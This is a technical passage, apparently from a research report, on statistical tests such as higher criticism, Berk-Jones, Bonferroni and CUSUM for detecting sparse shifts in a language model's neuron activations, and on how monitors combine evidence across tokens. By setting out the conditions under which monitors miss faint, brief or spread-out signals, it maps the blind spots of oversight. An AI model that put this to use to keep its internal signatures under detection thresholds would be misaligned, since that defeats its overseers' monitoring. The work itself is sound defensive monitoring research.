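Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism attains the detection boundary for every β between 1/2 and 1. Above the boundary, the excess at some cut-off grows as a power of n, so it eventually exceeds √(2 log log n), the level that the search over cut-offs reaches by chance.

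Berk-Jones has the same detection boundary as higher criticism. When the excess is small compared with the expected count, the two scores are almost equal, as with 130 p-values where chance predicts 100. When the observed count is many times the expected one, the Berk-Jones score grows more slowly than the higher criticism score, but still as a power of n. Jager and Wellner extended the result to every s from −1 to 2, and Walther proved it for the average likelihood ratio. The boundary is therefore no reason to prefer one of these tests to another.

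Bonferroni behaves differently, because its cut-off is always near the largest reading that chance produces, √(2 log n). It can succeed only if some shifted neuron gets that far, which requires r above (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β. This is the upper branch of the detection boundary, so Bonferroni is optimal for β of 3/4 or more. Below 3/4, the best cut-off is lower and Bonferroni needs a larger shift than necessary. For 4,096 neurons, the limits are:

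| Shifted neurons (m) | β | Shift needed by higher criticism and Berk-Jones | Shift needed by Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.72 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.19 |

In theory, the more elaborate tests have very little advantage for a signature of 16 neurons or fewer, but a substantial one at 32. The zero in the last row again comes from the scale.

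The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which picks out real effects while limiting the false-discovery rate (the expected share of picks that are wrong), also uses all the p-values. Used as an alarm, it goes off if p_(k) is at most αk/n for some k. Yet Donoho and Jin showed that its boundary is the same as Bonferroni's. The condition requires the number of small p-values to be at least 1/α times the expected number, or 100 times for α = 1%. In the example, 25 is only two and a half times the expected 10, so there is no alarm. For β below 3/4, the shifted neurons can raise a count by many standard deviations but only a small percentage, and a test based on the percentage misses them.

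Fisher's method adds up −2 log p_i over all the neurons. On harmless data, this sum has mean 2n and standard deviation 2√n, or 128 for 4,096 neurons. In the running example, the 16 shifted neurons add about 103, which is 0.8 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin proved that Fisher's method fails for every β above 1/2, at any shift up to √(2 log n), because the shifted neurons' contribution grows more slowly than √n. Like the plain average of the readings, the sum includes the chance variation of every ordinary neuron.

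### When the shifts are unequal

Bonferroni's disadvantage depends on all the affected neurons shifting by the same amount. Li and Fithian instead draw the shifts from a distribution. They prove that if its tails are no lighter than the bell curve's, then under mild regularity conditions Bonferroni attains the detection boundary for every β above 1/2. A few shifts are then much larger than the rest, so the best evidence is again among the most extreme readings.

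For example, suppose the shifts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. For τ above 1, detection is possible in the limit when β is below τ²/(τ² + 1). With 16 affected neurons out of 4,096, τ has to be above 1.4, and this threshold is the same for Bonferroni and higher criticism. If the shifts have power-law tails, modified higher criticism can have very low power, since most of the evidence may come from one or two neurons.

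Real signatures probably involve unequal shifts, which favours Bonferroni. Li and Fithian also point out that a Bonferroni alarm is easy to interpret. The operator knows which neuron's reading was too large, whereas an alarm from higher criticism shows only that there were too many small p-values.

Some neurons may also be more informative than others. *Thresholding the higher criticism test statistic for optimality in a heterogeneous setting* (Chan, 2023) studies a model in which some coordinates have more observations than others, so smaller changes can be detected in them. Plain higher criticism then does not reach the detection boundary, because the less informative coordinates add mostly noise. Chan restores optimality by computing the statistic for each k on only the coordinates with at least k observations, then taking the largest result. The same restriction improves Bonferroni. A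 monitor could use this method only if its operator knew in advance which neurons were more informative.

### Heavy-tailed activations

The results so far assume that ordinary readings follow a bell curve. With heavier tails, extreme readings are more common on harmless data, and Bonferroni loses power first. Donoho and Jin analysed the Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink as e^(−|x|). Higher criticism still attains the boundary for every β, but Bonferroni never does. For 16 shifted neurons out of 4,096, the two methods' limits, which were almost equal under the bell curve, are 2.0 standard deviations for higher criticism and 3.9 for Bonferroni.

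With tails that are heavier still, higher criticism falls short too. Arias-Castro and Ying (2019), in *Detection of sparse mixtures*, consider power-law tails, where the probability of a reading above t shrinks only as t^(−a). They parameterise the shift as μ = n^(r/(a+1)), so it grows much faster with n than it does under the bell curve. Any test that counts readings above a cut-off, including higher criticism, Berk-Jones and Bonferroni, then needs

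r > (1 + 1/a)(2β − 1)

A scan statistic, which counts the readings inside an interval, needs only r > 2β − 1. It searches all intervals [s, t] that contain at most half of the ordinary distribution for the largest value of

(N[s, t] − n F[s, t]) / √(n F[s, t](1 − F[s, t]) + 1)

where N[s, t] is the number of readings in the interval and F[s, t] is the probability that an ordinary reading falls there.

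The interval helps because the shifted readings cluster around μ, while many ordinary readings lie far beyond it. A count of everything above μ includes about n μ^(−a) ordinary readings. An interval of fixed width starting at μ includes only about n μ^(−a−1) of them, but still includes a good share of the shifted ones. For a = 3 and β = 2/3, the required shift grows as n^(1/12) for the scan and n^(1/9) for the other tests. At n = 4,096, these factors are 2.0 and 2.5, though the theory doesn't determine the constants that multiply them.

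If activations had such heavy tails, some neurons would produce very large values on harmless inputs often enough to hide a moderate shift elsewhere. Computing the p-values from the correct heavy-tailed distribution would keep the false-alarm rate right but would not recover the lost power. The smallest p-values would mostly come from ordinary neurons, and the shifted neurons would produce a cluster of p-values further from zero. Higher criticism has to count all the smaller p-values along with that cluster, whereas a scan can isolate the cluster.

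Scans have drawbacks that argue against adopting one straight away. Arias-Castro and Ying simulated 30,000 readings from Student t distributions, which have power-law tails. The scans performed better when the tails were very heavy, but higher criticism and Berk-Jones did better as the tails became lighter, even where theory favours the scans as the number of readings grows without limit. A layer of 4,096 neurons gives far fewer readings, so that theory may be an even poorer guide there. A full scan of such a layer also has to check more than eight million pairs of readings for each activation vector. The theory also assumes that all neurons have the same ordinary distribution and the same shift. If they differ, the cluster of p-values spreads out and the scan loses some of its advantage.

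*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) offers a test based on the signs of the readings, for use when the shape of the tails is unknown. The test sorts the readings from furthest from zero to nearest. Let S_k be the number of positive readings minus the number of negative ones among the first k. The statistic is the largest value of S_k/√k. If harmless readings are distributed symmetrically around zero, their signs behave like fair coin tosses, so the alarm threshold doesn't depend on the tails.

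This test attains the same boundary as higher criticism for the bell curve, the Laplace distribution and related shapes, but it is less sensitive in a layer of realistic size. In the running example, about 11 ordinary readings lie above 3 or below −3, and the shifted neurons add 2.5 readings above 3. The test's score is then about 0.7, compared with 1.1 for the higher criticism term. The test also works only if the shifts are upward and ordinary readings are symmetric around zero, so it can't be used on neurons whose activations the network cuts off at zero.

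## Which test works best at the size of a real network layer?

Higher criticism and Berk-Jones have the same detection boundary, but in a layer of a few thousand neurons their power can differ several-fold. The better choice depends mainly on how many neurons shift and how many false alarms the operator will accept.

### The price of a low false-alarm rate

Because the smallest p-value alone pushes the higher criticism score above a large value t with a probability of about 1/t², cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth multiplies the alarm threshold by about √10, or 3.2. The same cut adds only about 0.6 to the Berk-Jones threshold. Li and Siegmund calculated these thresholds:

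| False-alarm rate | Neurons | Higher criticism | Modified higher criticism | Berk-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 4.83 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.94 | 3.50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 31.0 | 4.97 | 4.14 |

The 1/t² rule alone would put the higher criticism thresholds at 4.5, 10 and 32 for false alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The smallest p-value causes about four fifths of the false alarms at the 5% rate and almost all of them at 0.1%.

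The number of neurons has little effect on the thresholds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the higher criticism threshold is 10.0 for both 400 and 30,000 neurons, while the Berk-Jones threshold rises from 3.45 to 3.63. Zhang, Jin and Wu (2017), in *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases*, computed exact thresholds for as few as ten measurements, where the higher criticism threshold is still 10.1.

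With such a high threshold, higher criticism depends mostly on the few smallest p-values. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, it needs 42 p-values below 0.01 to raise an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate and 108 at 0.1%, while Berk-Jones needs only 23 and 26. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, give an example with 100 measurements, half of which have p-values below 0.25. That is 5.8 standard deviations more than chance predicts, but higher criticism does not raise an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate. Berk-Jones does, because its term is 5.4 and its threshold is about 3.4.

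At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower, higher criticism is even closer to Bonferroni than it is at 1%, so a monitor that must meet that rate would gain little from the test's ability to add up many small shifts.

Modified higher criticism avoids the high threshold by searching fewer cut-offs. In *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, Qiu (2025) examined how narrowing the search affects power in general. Leaving out the smallest cut-offs greatly reduces power against very sparse changes, while leaving out the largest only slightly reduces power against moderately sparse ones.

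### Power in layers of 400 to 30,000 neurons

Li and Siegmund compared the tests by simulation in eleven cases. Each neuron shifted independently with a fixed probability, so the number of shifted neurons varied from run to run. The shifts varied slightly around their mean. The tests used two-sided p-values. Li and Siegmund ran most cases 10,000 times and the last four 1,000 times.

The table orders the cases by sparsity, where m is the expected number of shifted neurons. Li and Siegmund did not include Bonferroni, so its column comes from a direct calculation that assumes equal shifts.

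| Neurons | False-alarm rate | m | Shift | β | Bonferroni | Higher criticism | Modified higher criticism | Berk-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 5 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 5% | 4 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
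| 30,000 | 1% | 30 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 150 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 5% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 400 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Higher criticism beats Berk-Jones in the first four cases, by 0.04 to 0.07. Berk-Jones wins the other seven, often by much more. With 1,000 neurons and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, higher criticism detects a shift of 5 in two neurons 67% of the time, compared with 60% for Berk-Jones. When 50 neurons shift by 2, higher criticism detects it 11% of the time and Berk-Jones 79%.

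The fifth row is close to the running example of 16 neurons out of 4,096, but with a shift of 3 instead of 2. In that row, Berk-Jones detects 62% of cases and Bonferroni 45%. For the running example itself, a direct calculation with one-sided p-values shows that Bonferroni detects only 9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and 2% at 0.1%. The most any test could detect at those rates is 45% and 14%, respectively.

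At false-alarm rates of 1% or lower, Bonferroni comes within 0.09 of higher criticism. Li and Siegmund found that most of higher criticism's power comes from the smallest p-value, which explains why the two are so close. Modified higher criticism nearly matches Berk-Jones when dozens of neurons shift, but it almost never detects a shift in only two.

Letting the number of shifted neurons vary at random lowers these figures somewhat. When Li and Siegmund fixed the number, power typically rose by roughly 10%, except in some of the sparsest cases.

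The widest gaps in the table make Berk-Jones look more useful than it is. In the last four rows, m is above √n, where a sum over the whole layer works well. An approximate calculation gives the sum of squared readings a power of 0.83 to 0.93 in those rows, higher than Berk-Jones in every one. When 150 of 30,000 neurons are shifted, which puts m just below √n, the same sum would have a power of only about 0.54, compared with 0.68 for Berk-Jones. The middle three rows are therefore the best argument for Berk-Jones, because the change there is too spread out for Bonferroni and too sparse for a sum.

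### Up to a million neurons

Walther ran simulations with 10,000 and 1,000,000 readings at a 5% false-alarm rate. He used ten evenly spaced values of β from 1/2 to 1 and set the strength somewhat above the detection boundary, at r = 1.2ρ*(β) + 0.1. For example, with 10,000 readings and β = 3/4, ten readings shift by about 2.7. He estimated the alarm thresholds from 100,000 simulated harmless vectors and the power from 10,000 changed ones.

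Higher criticism had more power than Berk-Jones when β was above about 3/4, and less when β was below that. This fits the extra weight that higher criticism gives to the smallest p-values, which hold the best evidence only when β is above 3/4. The average likelihood ratio matched the better of the two tests in both ranges.

The limiting theory predicts that both tests will eventually catch every change in Walther's simulations, but even at a million readings their power was still low over a wide range of β. The difference between the two tests was larger than the gain from using a hundred times as many readings. Walther therefore recommends judging tests at these sizes mainly by simulation.

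Part of the reason is that the evidence grows slowly near the boundary. Another part is that, in the proofs for harmless data, the smallest log⁵ n or so p-values stop affecting the maximum only once n is large enough. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, log⁵ n is about 40,000, nearly ten times the number of neurons. It falls below n/2 only when n exceeds about a million. At any realistic size, the p-values left out of the theory include the ones that cause most of higher criticism's false alarms.

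Li and Siegmund conclude that Berk-Jones is clearly the better choice, while Walther finds that Berk-Jones and higher criticism each do better in some cases. Their results are more alike than these conclusions suggest, because in Li and Siegmund's eleven cases, too, higher criticism wins exactly when β is above 3/4. But nine of those cases use a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%, where higher criticism has a very high threshold, and four have β below 1/2, outside Walther's range. Walther uses a 5% rate, which is more favourable to higher criticism, and half of his values of β are above 3/4.

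Zhang and colleagues, also working at 5%, found that the number of shifted measurements matters more than their proportion. With five expected shifts, higher criticism was the best of the four tests they compared at every n they tried. When they kept the proportion at 5%, it did worse relative to the other tests as n grew. At the size of a network layer, five shifts is nearly the same as Walther's dividing line of β = 3/4, which corresponds to between five and six neurons out of 1,000 and eight out of 4,096.

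Moscovich and colleagues compared the sum of the readings, the largest reading, higher criticism and an exact form of Berk-Jones. They varied the number of shifted readings (m) and the size of the shift (μ), with 1,000 and 10,000 readings and a 5% false-alarm rate. They called a test a clear winner if the next best missed at least 1.1 times as many cases. The sum won when many readings shifted slightly, and higher criticism won when a few shifted a lot, with the largest reading close behind. Exact Berk-Jones won in between.

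Berk and Jones originally defined their test in its exact form. For each rank i, it computes the probability that the i-th smallest p-value in a harmless vector would be at least as small as the one observed, then keeps the smallest of these probabilities. The likelihood-ratio formula was a substitute for this calculation, which was hard to carry out in 1979. Moscovich and colleagues found that the two forms had similar power, so the choice between them matters little.

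### Computing the alarm threshold

The quickest method is a formula from the limiting theory. For both higher criticism and Berk-Jones it sets the threshold at √(2q), where

q = log log n + ½ log log log n − ½ log 4π − log(−log(1 − α))

and α is the intended false-alarm rate. For 10,000 neurons and a rate of 5%, the formula gives 2.94. Walther found that the true false-alarm rate was then 6.4% for Berk-Jones but 19.2% for higher criticism. Even with a million readings, the higher criticism rate was 18%. The formula treats every standardised count as if it followed a bell curve, which fails badly when chance predicts only one or two small p-values. An even simpler threshold, √(2 log log n), leads to false alarms on 46% of harmless vectors for higher criticism and 34% for Berk-Jones.

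Exact calculation avoids these errors. Each of these tests raises an alarm if, for some i, the i-th smallest p-value falls below a limit b_i that depends on the threshold. Harmless p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the probability of no alarm is

n! × the volume of the region where p_(1) ≤ p_(2) ≤ … ≤ p_(n) and every p_(i) ≥ b_i

This volume is an n-fold integral, which Moscovich and colleagues evaluate one variable at a time. The first integration gives a polynomial of degree 1, and each later one raises the degree by one, so the whole calculation takes on the order of n² operations. Rounding errors ruin a naive version at about n = 150. They report that a modified procedure with higher numerical precision gives accurate results for up to about 50,000 readings and takes about one second for 4,000.

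Moscovich (2020), in *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics*, describes a method that takes 0.15 seconds for 10,000 readings and works for hundreds of thousands. The operator finds a threshold by repeatedly halving a range of possible values, computing the false-alarm rate at each midpoint. This is needed only once for each layer size and false-alarm rate, so it adds no computation when the monitor runs. The same algorithm can calculate the test's power against a fully specified change.

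Simulation is the most flexible way to set a threshold, and it also works for the average likelihood ratio. If the neurons are independent, it needs only random numbers between 0 and 1, not activations from the network. But estimating low false-alarm rates takes many runs. For a standard error of a tenth of the rate, a rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 simulated vectors, and a rate of 0.01% takes about a million. None of these thresholds is reliable if the neurons are correlated.

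### Choosing a test

For a layer of n = 4,096 independent neurons with roughly equal shifts, the choice of test depends on how many neurons the operator expects to have shifted, and the useful dividing lines are n^(1/4) = 8 and √n = 64. For eight or fewer, higher criticism is a good choice at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 1% or below, Bonferroni is nearly as powerful and much simpler. Between eight and 64, Berk-Jones is the best of the three main tests, and its lead over higher criticism tends to widen as the false-alarm rate falls. Above 64, a sum over the whole layer is better.

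Berk-Jones is the best choice for an operator who doesn't know m. In Li and Siegmund's simulations, it trailed higher criticism by at most 0.07 and, even with m below √n, beat it by as much as 0.51. The average likelihood ratio may do better still at a 5% false-alarm rate, but Walther did not test it at the lower rates a monitor would need.

When shifts are very unequal, Bonferroni does well in simulation as well as in theory. Li and Fithian simulated 50,000 readings at a 5% false-alarm rate, drawing shifts from distributions that occasionally produce very large values. Bonferroni, higher criticism and Berk-Jones had similar power for β above 1/2, while the sum of squares did best for dense changes. Li and Fithian therefore suggest a hybrid test that raises an alarm if either the largest reading or the sum of squares is too high, with half the permitted false-alarm rate for each. In their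 simulations, it did about as well as higher criticism, or better, at every sparsity. Splitting the false-alarm rate raises the limit for a single reading only slightly. In a layer of 4,096 neurons at a 1% rate, the limit in either direction rises from 4.71 to 4.85.

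## How much does it help to combine many tokens?

A monitor can read every neuron at each token of a language model's response, so it can combine evidence across tokens as well as across neurons. If the same neurons stay shifted throughout the response and the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over 100 tokens makes the shift ten times as large relative to the noise. The gain is smaller if the noise is correlated between tokens, and it can disappear if the behaviour lasts only a few tokens.

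### A steady shift

If the monitor adds up each neuron's standardised readings over T independent tokens and divides the sum by √T, the result still follows N(0,1) on harmless data. A shift of μ on every token adds Tμ to a neuron's sum, so its combined reading follows N(μ√T, 1). The theory for a single vector then applies with μ√T in place of μ.

In the running example, suppose each of the 16 neurons shifts by 0.3 per token, far below the detection boundary of about 1.7. The combined shift reaches the boundary after 31 tokens and grows to 3 after 100 tokens. By direct calculation, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the Bonferroni test has a power of 29% after 100 tokens and 93% after 178 tokens, when the combined shift is 4.

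The monitor has to average each neuron's activation across tokens before it computes p-values. If it counted the high readings in each token's vector and then added the counts, the 16 neurons would raise the total over 100 tokens by at most 0.6 standard deviations, whatever the cut-off. Averaging first gives an excess of about five standard deviations at a cut-off of 3.5. For a linear probe, the order makes no difference, because the average of its scores equals the score of the average activation.

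Adding counts works better when a different set of neurons shifts at each token, because little evidence builds up in any one neuron. But the shift per token has to be larger. If a different 16 neurons shift by 2 at each token, the excess of readings above 3 grows from 1.1 standard deviations in one vector to about 3.5 over ten.

### Correlated tokens

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their activations resemble each other. In a simple model, a neuron's correlation with itself is φ at a distance of one token, φ² at two, and so on. The variance of an average over many tokens is then larger than under independence by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), and T tokens are worth only T(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. For a shift of 0.3 per token:

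| Lag-one autocorrelation (φ) | Variance factor | Tokens needed for a combined shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 3,900 |

Ignoring the correlation also greatly raises the false-alarm rate. If φ is 0.8 and the monitor divides by √T as before, the combined readings of harmless neurons have a standard deviation of about 3 instead of 1. About 650 of the 4,096 would exceed a threshold of 3, compared with five or six if the readings were uncorrelated.

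Real activations are less regular than this model. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured activations from two language models on ordinary text and found that the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector. This figure describes whole vectors, so it does not give φ for a single neuron. The correlations also changed with position in the text, so an operator cannot safely use one φ for a whole response. The operator could instead compare a response's average with those of harmless responses of similar length, which requires no formula.

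Signals that persist across tokens may help detection as well as hinder it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines features, which are directions in activation space that a second network learns to pick out. The signal along a feature's direction outlasted the token that activated it, and faded more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. A signature of unwanted behaviour might likewise outlast the words that trigger it.

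A monitor could also subtract the part of each reading that the previous token predicts. With φ = 0.8, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6. When a shift of μ begins, all of it appears in the remainder, where it equals 1.67μ standard deviations. On later tokens, the previous reading already contains the shift, so only μ/3 standard deviations are left. Detecting a steady shift of 0.3 therefore again takes 900 tokens. Subtraction is no better than averaging for a steady shift, but it makes a sudden onset easier to see.

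### Behaviour that lasts only a few tokens

Suppose the 16 neurons shift by 1 on nine independent tokens of a 900-token response. The combined shift is 3 over those nine tokens but only 0.3 over the whole response. The monitor therefore has to search for the right span, and each span it tries adds another chance of a false alarm.

A 900-token response contains 17,810 spans of up to 20 tokens. For a Bonferroni test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per response, searching all of them raises the limit for a single neuron from 5.0 to 6.7. The test is somewhat stricter than necessary because overlapping spans give similar results.

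Chan and Walther (2015), in *Optimal detection of multi-sample aligned sparse signals*, calculated how much searching for the span raises the detection boundary. In the limit of many sequences (here, neurons), the search makes no noticeable difference unless the ratio of the response's length to the span's length grows exponentially with the number of sequences. But at realistic sizes it does raise the boundary. For 16 of 4,096 neurons and a nine-token span in 900 tokens, their formula gives a boundary at a combined shift of about 2.2, compared with 1.7 for a known span. To be as detectable as with a known span, the behaviour would have to last about 1.7 times as long.

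Chan and Walther compute higher criticism or Berk-Jones on each span and subtract a penalty, which is larger for shorter spans because there are more of them. They prove that the Berk-Jones version reaches the new boundary at every sparsity, but their proof for higher criticism does not cover the sparsest changes. They also show that an approximate set of spans is enough, which reduces the computation from order nT² to order nT log T.

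Li and Siegmund ran such a search on simulated data modelled on the genetic problem of finding stretches of DNA that a few people carry in extra or missing copies. The data had 674 sequences of 40,929 positions each, which would correspond to 674 neurons and 40,929 tokens. It contained 155 signal spans, each three to ten positions long, and the tests searched spans of up to 20 positions.

With more than 800,000 spans to check, keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole search at 5% requires a rate of about 6 in 100 million per span. By the 1/t² rule, plain higher criticism would need a threshold of about 4,000. Li and Siegmund therefore computed it starting from the fourth-smallest p-value, which lowered the threshold to 20.0. The threshold was 9.3 for modified higher criticism and 5.98 for a version of Berk-Jones that concentrates on small p-values. For a 1% rate, the three thresholds rose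 to 24.1, 9.84 and 6.29.

The power here is the share of the 155 spans that each test found at the 5% rate:

| Shift per position | Sequences with the signal | Higher criticism (from the fourth p-value) | Modified higher criticism | Berk-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% (about 34) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 9% (about 61) | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 1% (about 7) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 4% (about 27) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
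| 2 | 1% (about 7) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2% (about 13) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Berk-Jones matched or beat both forms of higher criticism in every row. But in a separate comparison with a single span to find, a method by Siegmund, Yakir and Zhang that adds up likelihood ratios had more power than Berk-Jones in all seven settings, by 0.10 to 0.24. That method needs a guess at the fraction of sequences affected. Li and Siegmund ran it with guesses of 0.5% and 20%, splitting the false-alarm rate between the two guesses.

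### Raising an alarm during the response

A monitor that can interrupt a response has to check after every token whether a change has begun. Statisticians call this sequential change-point detection. They measure false alarms by the average run length, which is the expected time until the first false alarm on harmless data, and speed by the expected delay in detecting a real change.

Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, studied a change that starts at an unknown time in an unknown subset of data streams. For each possible starting time k, their rule combines every stream's readings since then into a standardised sum U. It raises an alarm when, for some k, the total over streams of

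log(1 − p₀ + p₀ e^(U²/2))

exceeds a threshold, with negative values of U set to zero. Here p₀ is the assumed fraction of affected streams. If p₀ is small, a stream adds little to the total until its U is large, so the many unaffected streams contribute less noise.

The time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, so the average run length determines the false-alarm rate per response. An average run length of 5,000 tokens, a common choice in simulations, gives a false alarm in almost 10% of 500-token responses. Lowering that rate to 0.1% would require an average run length of about 500,000 tokens.

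Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, derived the shortest possible delay from the √T rule. After k tokens a shift of μ has become μ√k, which must reach the detection boundary, so

k ≈ 2ρ*(β) log n / μ²

For the running example with a shift of 0.3, this gives the same 31 tokens as before. A long run length adds to the delay, and Chan's more general formula gives about 85 tokens for a run length of 500,000. Both figures come from large-n theory and assume independent tokens.

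Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, apply higher criticism to this problem. Each stream keeps a CUSUM, a running total that goes up when readings are high, goes down when they are ordinary, and restarts from zero whenever it would become negative. After every reading, the method turns the totals into p-values and computes higher criticism across the streams. They compared it with other rules on 10,000 streams, with a shift of 1 per reading and a run length of 5,000. The average delays, in readings, were:

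| Affected streams | Higher criticism | Smallest p-value | Chan's rule | Xie and Siegmund's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 64.5 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When up to ten streams are affected, higher criticism detects the change hardly faster than the smallest p-value does, which is similar to the result for a single vector at a low false-alarm rate. With 100 affected streams (√n), the two likelihood-based rules are clearly faster. Gong and colleagues also prove that higher criticism attains the shortest delay in the limit, but only for monitoring periods much shorter than log n. For 4,096 neurons, log n is about eight, so the simulations are a better guide than the theorem.

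Neurons may also start to shift at different times. The rules of Chan and of Xie and Siegmund assume one common starting time, whereas a separate CUSUM for each neuron allows different ones. Chan tested this with 100 streams that changed one after another, one per time step. For a shift of 0.5, a plain sum of CUSUMs raised an alarm after 20.7 steps on average, and his rule after 20.7 or 23.0, depending on p₀. For a shift of 1.3, his rule was faster, at about 8 steps against 10. Assuming a common start therefore added little delay in this test, but every stream eventually changed, whereas a sparse signature shifts only a few neurons.

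### Calibrating by shuffling the readings

The methods so far assume that the distribution of ordinary readings is known. Stoepker, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams*, avoid this assumption by using the data being tested. They average each stream and count how many averages exceed each of a range of cut-offs. They then shuffle all the readings across streams and times and average again to find the counts expected by chance. Their statistic is the largest standardised excess over the chance count, as in higher criticism, and they use its value on shuffled data to set the alarm threshold.

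If all ordinary readings are independent and share one distribution, the false-alarm rate never exceeds the stated one, however few streams there are. The test also attains the usual detection boundary for a broad class of distributions, provided that the length of the streams grows faster than log³ n, where n is the number of streams. For 4,096 neurons, log³ n is about 575, but the test did well on much shorter streams in simulations. When 12 or three of 1,000 streams were anomalous and each stream had 48 readings, it had almost as much power as a test given the true distribution. It can't work on a single token, because shuffling one reading per stream leaves the same set of averages.

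Neurons have different distributions, so the monitor would still have to standardise each one with reference data, and differences in shape would remain. Shuffling also destroys the correlation between tokens. If φ is 0.8, the real averages of harmless neurons vary about three times as much as the shuffled ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Stoepker and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with daily COVID-19 diagnoses in 355 Dutch municipalities. Their test raised an alarm in 113 of 146 five-day windows when applied to the raw counts, but in only 43 after they subtracted what the previous day's count predicted. The typical estimated autocorrelation was only about 0.2. Nobody knows which windows contained real local outbreaks, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

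### How activation monitors combine tokens

People who build probes to monitor language models face the same choice between averaging and searching. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the common ways to combine token scores into one: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, the highest mean over any window of fixed length, and weighted averages. Attention pooling is a weighted average whose weights the probe learns. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes that use the last token, the mean and attention pooling.

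Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many alarms on long inputs. One of their replacements takes the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so that a long harmless context can't dilute a short harmful passage. Another takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. In the running example, combining ten independent tokens would increase a shift of 0.3 to 0.95, still well below the boundary. A short window therefore suits strong, brief signals better than faint, lasting ones.

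Sequential methods are also beginning to appear. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating monitoring as change-point detection, and defining a change relative to what the preceding scores predict, because the scores are neither independent nor stable over time. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a CUSUM with a learned score to detect when a model starts making something up. At the same false-alarm rate, it raised an alarm 11 to 13 tokens after the onset, compared with 31 for a linear score on each token. These delays count only the onsets that the CUSUM caught. The paper also cites evidence that the first token of a made-up passage is much easier to detect (AUROC near 0.8) than the rest (0.5), so averaging over such a passage would mostly add noise.

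## Where do the p-values come from?

In practice, an operator has to work out each neuron's p-values from reference data, so the number and choice of reference examples limit what a monitor can detect.

### Ranking a reading among reference values

Suppose the operator has recorded a neuron's activation on B harmless inputs. The empirical p-value of a new activation x is

p = (1 + the number of reference values ≥ x) / (B + 1)

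If 12 of 9,999 reference values are at least as high as x, then p is 13/10,000, or 0.0013. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) compute p-values for a language model's neurons this way in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*. The formula doesn't require activations to follow a bell curve, because if the new input is harmless and comes from the same source as the reference inputs, its activation is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking.

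The 1 in the numerator counts the new activation. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software packages for a related kind of test leave it out and can return p-values of exactly zero. In a layer of 4,096 independent neurons with 10,000 reference values each, about a third of harmless vectors contain an activation above all of that neuron's reference values. Without the 1, the Bonferroni test would raise an alarm on all of these vectors.

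For a two-sided p-value, the monitor ranks the activation from both ends and doubles the smaller of the two p-values, so the lowest possible value becomes 2/(B + 1). It could instead rank activations by their distance from the reference mean, which keeps the minimum at 1/(B + 1). But if the neuron's distribution is skewed, activations in the long tail then get nearly all the small p-values, and the monitor may miss a shift towards the short side.

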